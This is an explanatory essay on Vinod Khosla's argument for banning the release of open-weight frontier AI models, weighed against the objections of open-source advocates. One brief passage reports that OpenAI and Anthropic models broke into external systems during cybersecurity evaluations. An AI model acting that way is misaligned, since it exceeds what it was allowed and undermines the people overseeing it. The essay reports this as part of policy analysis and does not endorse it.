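# Vinod Khosla's national-security case against open-weight frontier AI models

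## What Khosla wants kept closed, and what he would leave open

Vinod Khosla is an American venture capitalist who wants the United States to ban the public release of its most capable AI models. He co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and now heads Khosla Ventures, which in 2019 became the first institutional investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He wants the ban because of the rivalry with China, which he calls a "techno-economic war". He expects the country with the best AI to gain economic power and, through it, influence over the values and politics of other countries. In a March 2024 podcast from CAFE, he granted that a machine takeover could happen, but he put the risk of losing the AI race to hostile states orders of magnitude higher.

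### What a release gives away

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model can predict and then generate language, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* in Scientific American. Anyone with the final weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

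American laboratories generally keep their strongest models closed, which means that the weights stay on private servers and customers use the model through an app or a paid connection. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and change. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device.

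Khosla and most of the press call open-weight models "open source", but the strict sense of the term requires more. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that an open-source developer must also release the code, the tooling, and either the training data or a thorough account of it, so that outsiders can study the model and build on it. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". A rival needs only the weights to use a model, but one that wants to learn how to build the next model would much rather have the other materials.

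Publication is also permanent. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are out. They cannot cut off a user or correct a fault in copies on machines they do not own. A closed model can be withdrawn. Stanford HAI recounts that in 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make the AI company Anthropic take two of its models offline. No order could have done that to a file already on thousands of hard drives, so any rule of the kind Khosla wants has to act before release.

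### An open-source investor with one exception

Khosla makes his case as a supporter of open software. Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*, credits him with pioneering the idea of open source at Sun. That is generous, since Sun opened the code of its Java programming language only in the 2000s, long after Khosla had left for venture capital. His early backing of GitLab, whose platform for writing software has an open-source core, is better evidence of his support. He also told Joaquin (2024), in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, that a ban was an unusual position for him because he deeply supports open source.

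Khosla Ventures has also invested in at least one maker of open-weight models. In June 2026 it joined a $234 million funding round for Sarvam AI of Bengaluru, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI*. Sarvam had already promised to publish the models it was building under an Indian government programme, according to Outlook Business's *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. In early 2026 it released the weights of two models under a permissive licence, the larger with 105 billion parameters, according to the encyclopedia article *Sarvam 1*.

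This fits Khosla's position for now. Sarvam trained those models mainly for Indian languages, and the largest Chinese open-weight models of 2026 have more than twenty times as many parameters. But Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar says he wants to build "frontier-class AI systems from India". If Sarvam succeeds and keeps publishing weights, Khosla's firm will own part of a company making the kind of release Khosla would forbid in California, and engineers in Beijing will be able to download it as easily as they could a Californian one.

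The OpenAI investment, however, gives Khosla a financial interest in keeping frontier models closed. Khosla Ventures invested $50 million, twice his largest previous initial investment, at a valuation of $1 billion, and he wrote to his own investors to apologise for it. By March 2026 a new funding round valued OpenAI at $780 billion (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*). Khosla denies that the stake shapes his opinions (The Free Press Journal, *'My Investment In OpenAI Has No Impact On My Opinions'*). He says he was already thinking about China when he invested, because the Chinese company Baidu had been hiring away Google's best AI people from an office down the road and he thought the West needed another AI effort (Fortune, 2026, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be*). But he gave this account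 seven years later, when the policy argument was well under way.

### The rule in his own words

Several times in 2024, Khosla argued in much the same terms against open-sourcing the most powerful AI models. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) covers a quarrel on X on 2 March in which he compared releasing such models to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project. In a Bloomberg interview the same month, he opposed open-sourcing powerful technology because that would give it to China, Russia and North Korea, but said he was still a big fan of open source almost everywhere else, including in AI below the state of the art. The online transcript, CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*, has "should" where he evidently said "shouldn't". About a minute later, in a passage transcribed separately as CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI export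 controls*, he asked for export controls on state-of-the-art AI as tight as those on nuclear technology.

In May, Khosla told congressional staff and policy specialists at the US Capitol that the leading American models should be locked down, according to a Forbes feature that OODA Loop reposted. A Forbes reporter summarized his position as largely free development, with government control over certain advanced models to keep them from countries such as China, North Korea and Iran. In October, he told Albergotti that the ban should apply to "only state-of-the-art models".

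This is a narrow exception, because Khosla otherwise wants little government involvement. On the CAFE podcast, the host read from a September 2023 article in which Khosla warned that aggressive regulation or a slowdown could make the West lose the AI race. He wanted more spending on safety research instead.

He also lobbied for the ban in private. In a talk published in December 2024, he told Joaquin that he had started well before that summer, when the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay urging the government to treat AI as a military secret. Khosla said he had spent two years talking to Republicans and Democrats, including many senators, and had also spoken to the CIA and a national security adviser. By his own account, the politicians were "hugely receptive", but American companies continued to publish weights afterwards.

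The December 2024 talk is the latest statement found in which Khosla explicitly asks for weights to stay closed. In his March 2026 interview with Fortune, he repeated the case for beating China but didn't discuss open weights. He also said he agreed with all of the Trump administration's AI policy, though a little earlier he had said "mostly". Taken literally, full agreement is hard to reconcile with a ban on open weights. Nolan (2025) reported in *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'* that the investor Anjney Midha had credited the administration's AI Action Plan with clearing the way for American developers and expected a wave of open-weight models to follow.

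In July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Khosla agreed with the Trump adviser David Sacks that the United States was hurting itself by over-regulating. He added that its immigration policy was scaring off talent (TNW, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*, 2026). TNW did not report him calling for American weights to be closed. He may have softened his position or may have been answering other questions, but neither report includes a retraction.

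### Research, data centres and unfinished work

Khosla would hold back research as well as weights. He told Joaquin that he would prefer the Chinese to publish their research and the Americans not to. A paper that explains a training method helps any competent laboratory build its own model, even if no weights are released. A rule against publishing research would therefore go well beyond a ban on releasing models, since it would also bind companies whose models are entirely closed, and perhaps universities.

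Khosla is more relaxed about the Gulf states. Albergotti asked him about American sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, which some security officials opposed because of the country's links to China. Khosla thought putting a data centre there was "probably fine", but sending technology still in development would not be. He did not say how to keep the two apart. A data centre that trains or serves a leading model has to hold that model's weights, at least while it runs, so the safety of the arrangement depends on the site's physical and network security. When Albergotti pressed him on whether a host country could extract anything valuable, Khosla said it was hard to say what could be got from what.

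He saw a similar leak in closed models. OpenAI had just released a model that reasons through a problem before answering, but the company would not let users ask how the model had reached a conclusion. Khosla said this was because the answer might contain hints about the technology. He added that some models can be reverse-engineered. Distillation, the best-known way of learning from a closed model, involves training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It requires access to the answers but not the weights, so a ban on publishing weights would not stop it.

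### The vetting concession

In the same December talk, Khosla suggested that open-source AI might coexist with national security if government agencies vetted models before release. He said OpenAI had held back its latest model for a month or two so that the national security agencies could examine it first, and that other companies seemed to be adopting the practice, "although not Meta". Meta was then the leading American publisher of open weights. Khosla then repeated that the United States should not open-source cutting-edge technology to China.

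He may not be able to have both. Government examiners can test whether a model helps its user break into computer networks or make a weapon. A model could pass every such test and still make Chinese industry more productive, which is the harm Khosla talks about most. To detect that harm, the examiners would have to judge how much a release would help a competitor, and nearly any model close to the frontier would help a lot. Vetting before release therefore suits someone who fears misuse better than it suits Khosla, unless he is willing to allow the release of some economically valuable models.

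### Where the line would fall

Khosla has given no threshold for "state of the art", and a legislator would need one. The easiest to apply is computing power: a law would set an amount of computation, and any model trained with more than that would stay closed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses such a limit, 10^25 operations, to identify models for extra duties. A developer can estimate the number before training starts. But researchers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so a fixed limit lets through stronger models every year, while still covering large old models that nobody considers remarkable anymore.

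Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead judges models by their capabilities. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that his company has never advocated a ban. By this standard, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon stays dangerous even after better models are released.

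Khosla's phrase "state of the art" suggests that he means a model's rank, and the lead over China that he wants to protect is also relative. A restriction based on rank is useful only for a limited time. Suppose an American laboratory finishes the best model in the world in January, and in May a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model just as good. The ban would have protected the American lead for four months. After that, it would keep very little from Chinese companies, because they could download the Chinese model, and the January model would soon be ordinary anyway.

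That interval is the open-closed gap, and two estimates of it from July 2026 are similar. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Hedlin reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which looked only at cyber capabilities, estimated 4–7 months.

Whether a model is state of the art also depends on the ranking used. According to TNW, Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for one kind of coding but third on a general index. Khosla has not said how far down a ranking a ban should reach. A ban on only the best model would still allow the release of a runner-up that is almost as good, while a ban on the top ten would cover a large part of the industry.

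In August 2025, OpenAI, which Khosla had backed, released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Early that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published its R1 model, which matched or beat several leading American models on key tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then admitted that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. OpenAI still kept its frontier models closed, including GPT-5, which came out the same week as the gpt-oss models. Nolan describes the gpt-oss models as cheaper, more accessible alternatives to the frontier models. Because they ranked below the frontier, Khosla's rule allowed OpenAI to publish their weights.

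Khosla's other remarks are harder to reconcile with the gpt-oss release. The models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and anyone who runs them at home can read those steps. Less than a year earlier, Khosla had described OpenAI hiding this kind of material for fear of giving the technology away. The models were also free to every company in China, and a free model can be very valuable to a business even if it isn't the best in the world. The strongest defence of the release, on his terms, is that China did not need it. Two months later, Nolan quoted Midha as saying that the most powerful open models, apart from France's Mistral and a few small American ones, were "really China's game right now".

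## Khosla's argument: economic war with China and the nuclear comparison

Khosla has made his case in pieces. Most of it appears in Khosla's *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*, an undated essay on his firm's website, and the rest comes from talks and interviews. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. AI multiplies labour and expertise. Khosla writes in the essay that within twenty years it could do up to 80% of 80% of all economically valuable work, or nearly two-thirds.
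2. The country that leads in AI gains economic power. He expects its economy to grow faster, and expects it to be able to supply the world with almost free AI doctors and teachers.
3. Economic power lets that country spread its values. It "lets you influence social policy or ideology", he told his Capitol audience in May 2024, according to Konrad (2024), in *Inside The Silicon Valley Influence Battle For AI's Future*.
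4. China means to win. Khosla's evidence in the essay is China's 14th five-year plan, which he reads as a declaration of intent to win in AI and 5G wireless.
5. Publishing frontier weights gives the technology to China, Russia and North Korea. He made this point on Bloomberg in March 2024, and the CEOInterviews transcript has him adding that they were already "benefiting a lot" from state-of-the-art open source.
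6. The United States should therefore keep frontier weights closed, as he told Albergotti.

Khosla defends only the first four of these in the essay. He asks for three policies there: strong export controls, a bill to bring in highly educated technology workers, and a ban on foreign companies opening AI research offices in the United States. A reader could agree with all three and still want American companies to publish their weights. Khosla doesn't mention open weights in the essay, in his 13,000-word paper *AI* (Khosla Ventures, September 2024), or in the May 2025 slides of the same title.

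### From a published model to a lost lead

Publishing a model brings Chinese companies level with it, not ahead, so Khosla's argument needs a reason why being level is dangerous. His remarks about deployment supply one. He writes in the essay that the West may resist AI because of job losses, while China would use "Tiananmen-style tactics" to push it through. In May 2023 he said that China could "take many more risks, make many more errors" (Prakash, 2023, *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks*). If two countries have the same model, the one that puts it to work faster gains more from it. Khosla does not connect these points himself, but his case is much weaker without them.

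Khosla's argument also depends on the ban slowing China down. He told Konrad that closing the best models would keep rivals playing catch-up, and said, "I don't buy the cat's-out-of-the-bag argument." Four months later, in the September 2024 paper, he wrote that "the cat is already out of the bag". The two remarks are compatible if he meant the newest American models in the interview and AI in general in the paper. But he also wrote in the paper that small teams could now build and train AI with minimal resources. If that were true of frontier models, closing the American ones would achieve little.

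In a talk at Stanford University, Khosla argued that open-sourcing lets foreign countries benefit from a technology without changing their values or contributing anything of their own, according to APARC's *Vinod Khosla Shares Insights Into Future of Sino-American Tech Competition*. On this view, an AI lead brings political influence because other countries depend on the leader's technology, and a company that publishes its weights gives up that influence.

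His investments conflict with this argument. He said in Rajvanshi (2024), *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*, that countries with large populations would want their own models, and that his firm was the first to invest in the idea. Japan, he said, would need a Japanese model for national defence. Vivek Raghavan, the chief executive of Sarvam AI, told Konrad that he wanted India to depend on neither China nor the United States. If Khosla is right about such countries, they will refuse the dependence that was supposed to give America influence. His argument would then apply mainly to countries that cannot afford their own model, and these may be the ones most attracted to a free Chinese one.

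Khosla also assumes that someone can win the AI race. Rhodium Group says in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like or what geopolitical returns it would bring. Khosla has not said how large a lead would count as winning, or how long a country would have to hold it.

### The history of the "techno-economic war"

The Stanford talk contains the earliest known use of the phrase. Khosla probably gave it in April 2023. APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research centre, placed it a few weeks after a House committee united in criticism of TikTok, and that committee questioned the company's chief executive on 23 March. Khosla described the war as still to come, but he already counted open-sourcing among the things that might cause the West to lose it, almost a year before his quarrel with Andreessen.

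In early May, Khosla was predicting that an economic war with China would start soon and last two decades, according to a Bloomberg caption in Stars and Stripes (2023). He was also arguing against an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. In the essay, which is probably the September 2023 article that the CAFE host read from, he described the economic war as already under way. He wrote that three things had accelerated it: the pandemic had exposed Western dependence on Chinese supply chains, the war in Ukraine had done the same for energy, and AI had suddenly improved. In March 2026 he told Fortune that "we shouldn't call it anything other than a war".

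Long before this, Khosla was among the first backers of American solar start-ups and lost money when China upended that market, Richard Waters of the Financial Times recalls. Khosla also said on Bloomberg in March 2024 that he had originally backed OpenAI because the world needed a source of AI outside China, according to CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI-Microsoft relationship*. He repeated that explanation to Fortune at least two years later.

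Khosla's timetable has changed more than any other part of his argument. In 2023 he expected AI to be capable of most work in 20 years, and in the September 2024 paper he said 25. He moved the date to around 2030 in his slides (Khosla 2025, *AI*) and kept it there in 2026. This matters for the ban because a delay of a few months is trivial in a contest of two decades but worth more if the contest is mostly over by 2030.

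His tone about China has softened a little. At Stanford he spoke of a war between Western and Chinese political philosophy. In 2026 he told Fortune that he "couldn't argue that that's a bad system" and simply preferred democracy. His central claim is still that whichever country wins in AI will win economically and then shape politics elsewhere.

### Why he ranks China above runaway AI

Unlike many people who want to keep weights closed, Khosla isn't afraid that AI will escape human control. According to Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*, he told a conference in December 2023 that the risk of sentient AI killing humanity was about the same as that of an asteroid doing so, and that the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher. He called sentient AI "not worthy of a conversation". In the essay he ranks the risk from sentient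 AI below that from an asteroid. One of the dangers he describes instead is Chinese bots that hold private conversations with individual Western voters, without the restraints that Western developers try to build into their models.

Khosla gives no probabilities, and his asteroid comparison does little to show that the danger from China is large. An asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity strikes roughly once in a hundred million years, which is about a one-in-a-million chance per century. A risk three orders of magnitude higher would still be one in a thousand. Khosla plainly thinks the danger from China is far greater than that, but his reasons are his premises about economic power and values.

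By September 2024 Khosla was taking runaway AI more seriously, though falling behind China still scared him most. He wrote in the Khosla Ventures paper that an independent, malevolent AI was "probably the most significant threat AI poses", and that AI rapidly surpassing human control was a real possibility. He wanted more federal money for safety research, and mandatory off switches once researchers had tested them.

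The asteroid comparison has become less convincing. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into external systems during cybersecurity evaluations, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported. Khosla can drop the comparison and still argue for the ban, because none of the five premises behind the ban depends on runaway AI being unlikely. But he would find it harder to defend his demand that American laboratories go as fast as possible.

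### One ban and few other rules

Khosla seems to judge regulations by whether they would slow American companies more than Chinese ones. A pause in development would do so, because American labs would stop and Chinese labs might not. He thinks a ban on publishing weights would not, since American labs could still train models as fast as they liked and sell access to them.

Khosla accepts some other rules. He told Rajvanshi that regulation had a role and that President Biden's executive order on AI was "reasonably balanced". That order called for developers to share test results with the government and for new safety standards before release. He thought Europe had gone too far, and that requiring developers to fully explain how a model works before deploying it would be too much. Confino reported that, in his quarrel with Andreessen, Khosla agreed that the government should provide cyber protection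 for all state-of-the-art AI and require companies to have it. By March 2026 he was calling politics the biggest danger to AI adoption. His example in Munis (2026), *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*, was a New York bill to stop AI from giving medical or legal advice.

Khosla's low opinion of government complicates his case for a ban, though. He told Albergotti that officials cannot keep up with AI because they cannot pay for the best engineers, and cannot change policy every six or twelve months as companies change their plans. A ban may need less expertise than a full safety regime, but it needs at least as much speed, because somebody would have to decide which models count as state of the art and revise that decision about as often as companies change their plans.

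### "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

Khosla put this question to Andreessen on X in March 2024 and repeated the comparison to the Manhattan Project in his talk with Joaquin that December. The project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He could mean that AI is as destructive as a bomb, that it is as decisive for national power, or that it deserves as much secrecy.

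The claim about destruction has some support in what Khosla told Konrad: "A bomb affects one area. AI will affect all areas simultaneously." But a technology can affect every area of life without destroying any of them, and in the September 2024 paper Khosla called the nuclear analogy for existential risk "somewhat misplaced", arguing that nuclear weapons have an immediate and clear destructive potential, while AI is a tool that people can design and guide. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and another early OpenAI investor, was more explicit about mass killing. He told Konrad that somebody could train a freely available model to produce a bioweapon capable of killing 100 million people.

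Khosla's other remarks are mostly about power and secrecy. During the same quarrel on X, he wrote that AI was also about "winning economically and politically globally". When he asked for nuclear-style export controls on Bloomberg, he said he was talking not only about national security but also about "political power coming from economic power", according to the CEOInterviews transcript.

A technology can be decisive for national power without being a good candidate for secrecy. Khosla likens AI to the steam engine, which multiplied muscle as AI multiplies the mind. Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by law, forbidding skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized how a cotton-spinning machine worked, and helped start the American textile industry. Because Britain's laws protected a commercial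 technology for economic reasons, they are a closer precedent for Khosla's policy than the bomb is, though a less encouraging one.

The nuclear comparison works best for irreversibility, since nobody can recall published weights or make a rival government forget how to build a bomb. It also illustrates the value of a head start. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Soviet spies at Los Alamos helped Moscow catch up quickly, as Fortune (2024) recounts. But that monopoly lasted far longer than the few months that separated the best closed and open models in July 2026, and it still didn't stop Stalin from installing communist governments across Eastern Europe. Khosla could reply that he expects influence to come from economic strength rather than weapons, but that would make the bomb a poor example.

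The nuclear comparison starts to fail because model weights are so easy to copy. A government that stole the design of the bomb still needed uranium or plutonium, which took large plants and years of work to produce and could be kept under guard. Weights are the finished product, and they can be copied for almost nothing. Publishing them therefore gives away more than publishing the bomb's design would have, which helps Khosla's case. But a single theft is also enough to lose them, which makes them much harder to keep secret.

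Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since a company with a model's weights still needs chips to serve millions of users. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since late 2022. But Gordon notes that the Trump administration has considered allowing some sales, and that Chinese open models often run well on limited hardware.

Frontier AI also has far more civilian uses than the bomb did. Khosla wants everyone on the planet to have an AI doctor. He told Konrad that plenty of open tools would remain and that foreigners could license the rest. Under his rule, then, foreigners could still use the best American models but could not run them on their own machines or modify them without permission.

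Finally, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, while private companies build frontier AI and sell it around the world. *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, a blog post from the business school IESE, notes that Khosla makes the comparison without calling for nationalisation. His reason is that he thinks governments are too slow and cannot hire the right people. But he is then asking for wartime secrecy from companies whose engineers can resign and join a competitor.

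### Why he rules out treaties

The nuclear powers eventually added arms control to secrecy, but Khosla rejects arms control for AI. He writes in his essay that deployed AI cannot be verified the way nuclear and biological weapons can, which makes global treaties "unenforceable and a fool's errand". In his 2025 slides, he adds that nobody can trust Xi and Putin.

If China will not reliably restrain itself, the United States can only move faster, which is why Khosla opposes broad regulation, and keep what it has from its rivals, which is why he wants export controls and closed weights. His argument therefore depends heavily on rejecting treaties, but he gives little support for rejecting them. Verification exists for governments that do not trust each other, so distrust of Xi is not a separate objection if inspectors can check what he does. Khosla also says the use of nuclear weapons is obvious,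 but nuclear treaties mostly limit tests, materials and missiles rather than use. The equivalent for AI might be inspecting chips and large data centres, and he does not discuss whether that could work. Biological weapons are also an odd example of verifiability, because the 1972 convention against them has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. That history supports his distrust of treaties, but not the contrast he draws with AI.

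Without a treaty, an American ban would bind only American publishers. It would not have affected China's Kimi K3, which Axios describes as an open-weight model with frontier-level performance. An agreement not to publish frontier weights would be unusually easy to check, because anyone can see when a company posts a model for download. Khosla's objection that nobody can verify the use of AI therefore does not apply to publication, which is the only thing he wants to ban. Secret transfers would still be possible, however, and China may see no reason to sign.

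## The replies of open-source advocates

Yann LeCun thinks that keeping American weights closed would do little to hold China back, because Chinese researchers can build frontier models without them. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he argued with Khosla on X in 2024. Marc Andreessen also answered Khosla by name, saying that American labs were too poorly guarded to keep secrets. Most other advocates were replying to people who fear AI itself, or to a Trump administration that seemed ready to ban Chinese models. Their replies need some adapting before they apply to Khosla's argument.

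### LeCun against Khosla

LeCun had already complained about people like Khosla, without naming him, during the March 2024 quarrel. He wrote that nobody wanted to ban closed AI, but that some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open AI, and that some of them invoked "military and economic security" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

LeCun responded to Khosla by name on 12 May. According to Benzinga's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Clashes With Early OpenAI Investor Vinod Khosla* (2024), he accepted that Khosla was "genuinely worried about China getting its hands on it" but called the worry misguided. He argued that Chinese scientists and engineers were talented enough to innovate on their own, and that Beijing was more afraid of losing control of AI than democratic governments were. He also argued that a democratic future needs a wide variety of AI assistants, which only open platforms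 can provide because many different groups can adapt them.

LeCun repeated the point about Chinese talent that November, after reports that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military question-answering tool, ChatBIT, on Meta's open-weight model Llama. *Meta, AI, and the US Military* (Arnold, 2024) quotes him as saying that Chinese scientists "don't really need our open-source LLMs", though these researchers had apparently found one useful. A team that could build its own model may still save months by downloading somebody else's, and Khosla hopes to deny China roughly that much time. But as Chinese laboratories have improved, downloads have saved them less time, which has strengthened LeCun's argument.

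LeCun's claim about Beijing's fears contradicts Khosla's expectation that China would force AI on its population. As evidence, LeCun said that China keeps its citizens off Western chatbots, much as it bans Wikipedia, according to The Free Press Journal. That restricts ordinary users, but a Chinese company can still download American weights, train them further until the answers satisfy the censors, and sell the result at home. Fear of losing control also hasn't kept China from promoting open models. By the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping was pitching cheap, open AI to the rest of the world, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

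LeCun's argument for a variety of models has little to do with China. IESE reports that he compares AI models to newspapers. He expects the models to control what people see far more than operating systems do today, so he wants many models with different biases to counterbalance one another. Khosla's rule would still allow variety below the frontier, but if most people prefer the best assistants, a handful of companies would decide how those assistants behave.

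In November LeCun also told Khosla that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, are not "some sort of doomsday device" but "more like Linux or Wikipedia". He granted that China's access carried risks but thought the benefits far outweighed them. The comparison is a good answer to someone who expects AI to kill everyone, but Khosla's worry is mostly economic. Linux is free and as useful in China as in the United States. LeCun sees that as a gain for everyone, but Khosla wants to protect a lead over China, so he would have to treat China's benefit as a drawback.

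In a post that IESE quotes, Khosla agreed with LeCun that sharing work with as many people as possible is the fastest way to make progress, and called that "basic science". He said frontier AI was different, and again compared it to the Manhattan Project. He therefore accepts slower progress to keep the technology from rivals. LeCun denies that America faces this choice, and said after testifying to the Senate that openness "is what keeps the US ahead".

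In the November exchange, Khosla agreed that he was "paranoid about China". He also defended his record on open source, citing GitLab and Sun's NFS, a system that lets computers share files over a network. NFS is an odd example because Sun published the specification so that competitors could build compatible systems, and NFS became a standard partly because they did. Advocates of open weights hope American models will spread in the same way.

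### Who profits from which view

LeCun began his May post by saying that Khosla could clearly "profit financially from a closed approach to AI", but added that he did not think this was Khosla's main reason. In November he called Khosla's scepticism understandable because Khosla was "quite paranoid about China" and "heavily invested in OpenAI".

Khosla replied that his investment in OpenAI "has no impact on my opinions", just as his tax status doesn't affect his views about tax. He said he had lobbied for a carried-interest tax that the venture capitalists' trade association opposes. Carried interest is the share of a fund's profits that its managers keep, and American law taxes much of it at a lower rate than wages. The change would cost Khosla money, so the example shows that he sometimes argues against his own interest. It can't show that he is unbiased about open weights, where his opinion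 favors his investment.

Khosla opposes open weights more strongly than OpenAI does in public, which complicates the charge that he is only defending OpenAI's interests. OpenAI and GitLab, both of which he has backed, signed a July 2026 letter against prohibiting open weights. Khosla Ventures was not on the list of signatories in early August.

The critics have money at stake as well. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving Llama away lost it few sales and put pressure on competitors that charge for their models. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, and The Next Web's *The 'godfather of AI' called xAI a failure* describes his billion-dollar start-up as a bet against the approach of the leading laboratories. Andreessen co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in publishers of open weights such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Nvidia sells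 the chips that run both open and closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspects that business interests motivate most of the industry's talk of democracy and American leadership.

Khosla's motive for making a claim does not affect whether it is true. Whether Chinese laboratories gain six months from American weights, for example, does not depend on his owning part of OpenAI. His stake is a good reason to be careful where everyone has to take his word, as with his account of why he invested. It matters much less for questions outsiders can investigate, such as how quickly Chinese models catch up.

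IESE argues that proposals to license the development of powerful models favour large incumbents and burden start-ups, especially those that want to share their models for free. Even if Khosla had no personal stake, he would have to decide whether delaying China is worth that loss of competition.

### The case that openness is safer

Advocates have argued since at least 2023 that open models make the United States more secure. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made an early version of this argument in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), which he sent to a Senate forum three months before Khosla's quarrel with Andreessen. He was answering people who predict that AI will end humanity, and he did not mention Khosla. He compared open source to peer review, saying that thousands of people search the code for flaws that a closed developer might miss for years.

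Casado also told the senators, wrongly, that the AI industry had solved the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. Third Way's *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025), a report from a centre-left Washington think tank that also favours openness, calls a large model's billions of parameters "nearly inscrutable". Outsiders therefore can't check weights line by line as they would a program, but they can run the model as often as they like, study its internal activity and retrain it to see which safeguards break, all without asking the developer. University researchers gain most, because few of them could afford to train a comparable model.

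Casado shares most of Khosla's premises about China. He says that losing the lead in AI would reduce America's military strength, economic growth and influence over the world's norms. But he expects restrictions to make America lose that lead, because incumbents would use the rules to shut out the start-ups that keep American technology advancing.

Third Way published its report on 30 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 caused American technology shares to fall. The report responds to the general case against open models rather than to Khosla's, and relies on two precedents, one of which is encryption. In 1977 the US government published an encryption standard for public use. Experts trust a cipher only after others have publicly tried to break it, so publication improved encryption, even though criminals could use it too. The government adapted, for instance by paying specialists to break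 into particular phones. But a published cipher protects messages because the key stays secret, and published weights have no equivalent key.

The second precedent is Android. Google let phone makers around the world use its operating system, and by the time of the report 3.9 billion people had phones running this American-made software. Third Way hopes that American open models will spread the same way, but warns that AI may develop differently. One difference is that Google kept control of its app store and services, which most phone makers outside China wanted, while a developer that posts its model's weights has no comparable hold on users. Third Way also mentions that Huawei built HarmonyOS on Android. This is close to what Khosla fears, because a Chinese company used free American technology to make a rival product.

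Third Way concedes that some people will misuse open models, but argues that closed ones are not safe either. Iran used ChatGPT to try to interfere in an American election. The report also expects that Chinese spying and distillation will make it practically impossible to protect closed models "indefinitely". However, even a delay of some months serves Khosla's purpose.

### Whose models the world builds on

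Andreessen Horowitz has since focused more on the influence a country gains by supplying open models. Writing for the firm, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that developers will build most new AI on open models because these are cheap and easy to modify. They argue that the country supplying those models will therefore supply the "default layer", with its own values and incentives built in. They worry that China is already ahead in supplying them, and want the US government to buy open-source tools and help pay for the computing power that start-ups and researchers need.

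This may be the hardest argument for Khosla to answer, because it accepts his goal of spreading American values and disputes only the means. The American models his rule exempts would not help much, because developers who can download a Chinese model only a few months behind the best models will not choose a much weaker American one out of loyalty. To compete, American companies would have to publish models about as close to the frontier as the Chinese ones, and Khosla has never said whether his ban would allow that.

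Ramaswamy and Perault also oppose rules that would amount to a ban, such as a requirement that developers revoke a user's licence, which the publisher of an open-source model cannot do. They would rather the law punish people who use AI to cause harm. That works for fraud or hacking, at least when American courts can reach the culprit, but it does not address lawful use by Chinese industry, which is Khosla's main concern.

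The US government has considered restricting open-weight models before. Ramaswamy and Perault recall that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, studied the risks that open weights add to those of closed models and advised monitoring rather than restriction. At the end of the Biden administration, Commerce's export-control bureau left open-weight models out of a new export rule because it judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks".

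Ramaswamy and Perault see a bipartisan consensus forming, but some Democrats share Khosla's position. In July 2025 five senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, objected to the Trump administration's plan to encourage the spread of American open-weight models. They wrote that restricting such models was another way to stop Chinese advances, according to Axios (2025).

Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, goes further. According to a summary of his talk, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), he thinks that secrecy at American labs was always a delusion and that closing models gave Beijing cultural influence.

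### Huang and the July 2026 letters

After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the Trump administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. A White House official later dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation".

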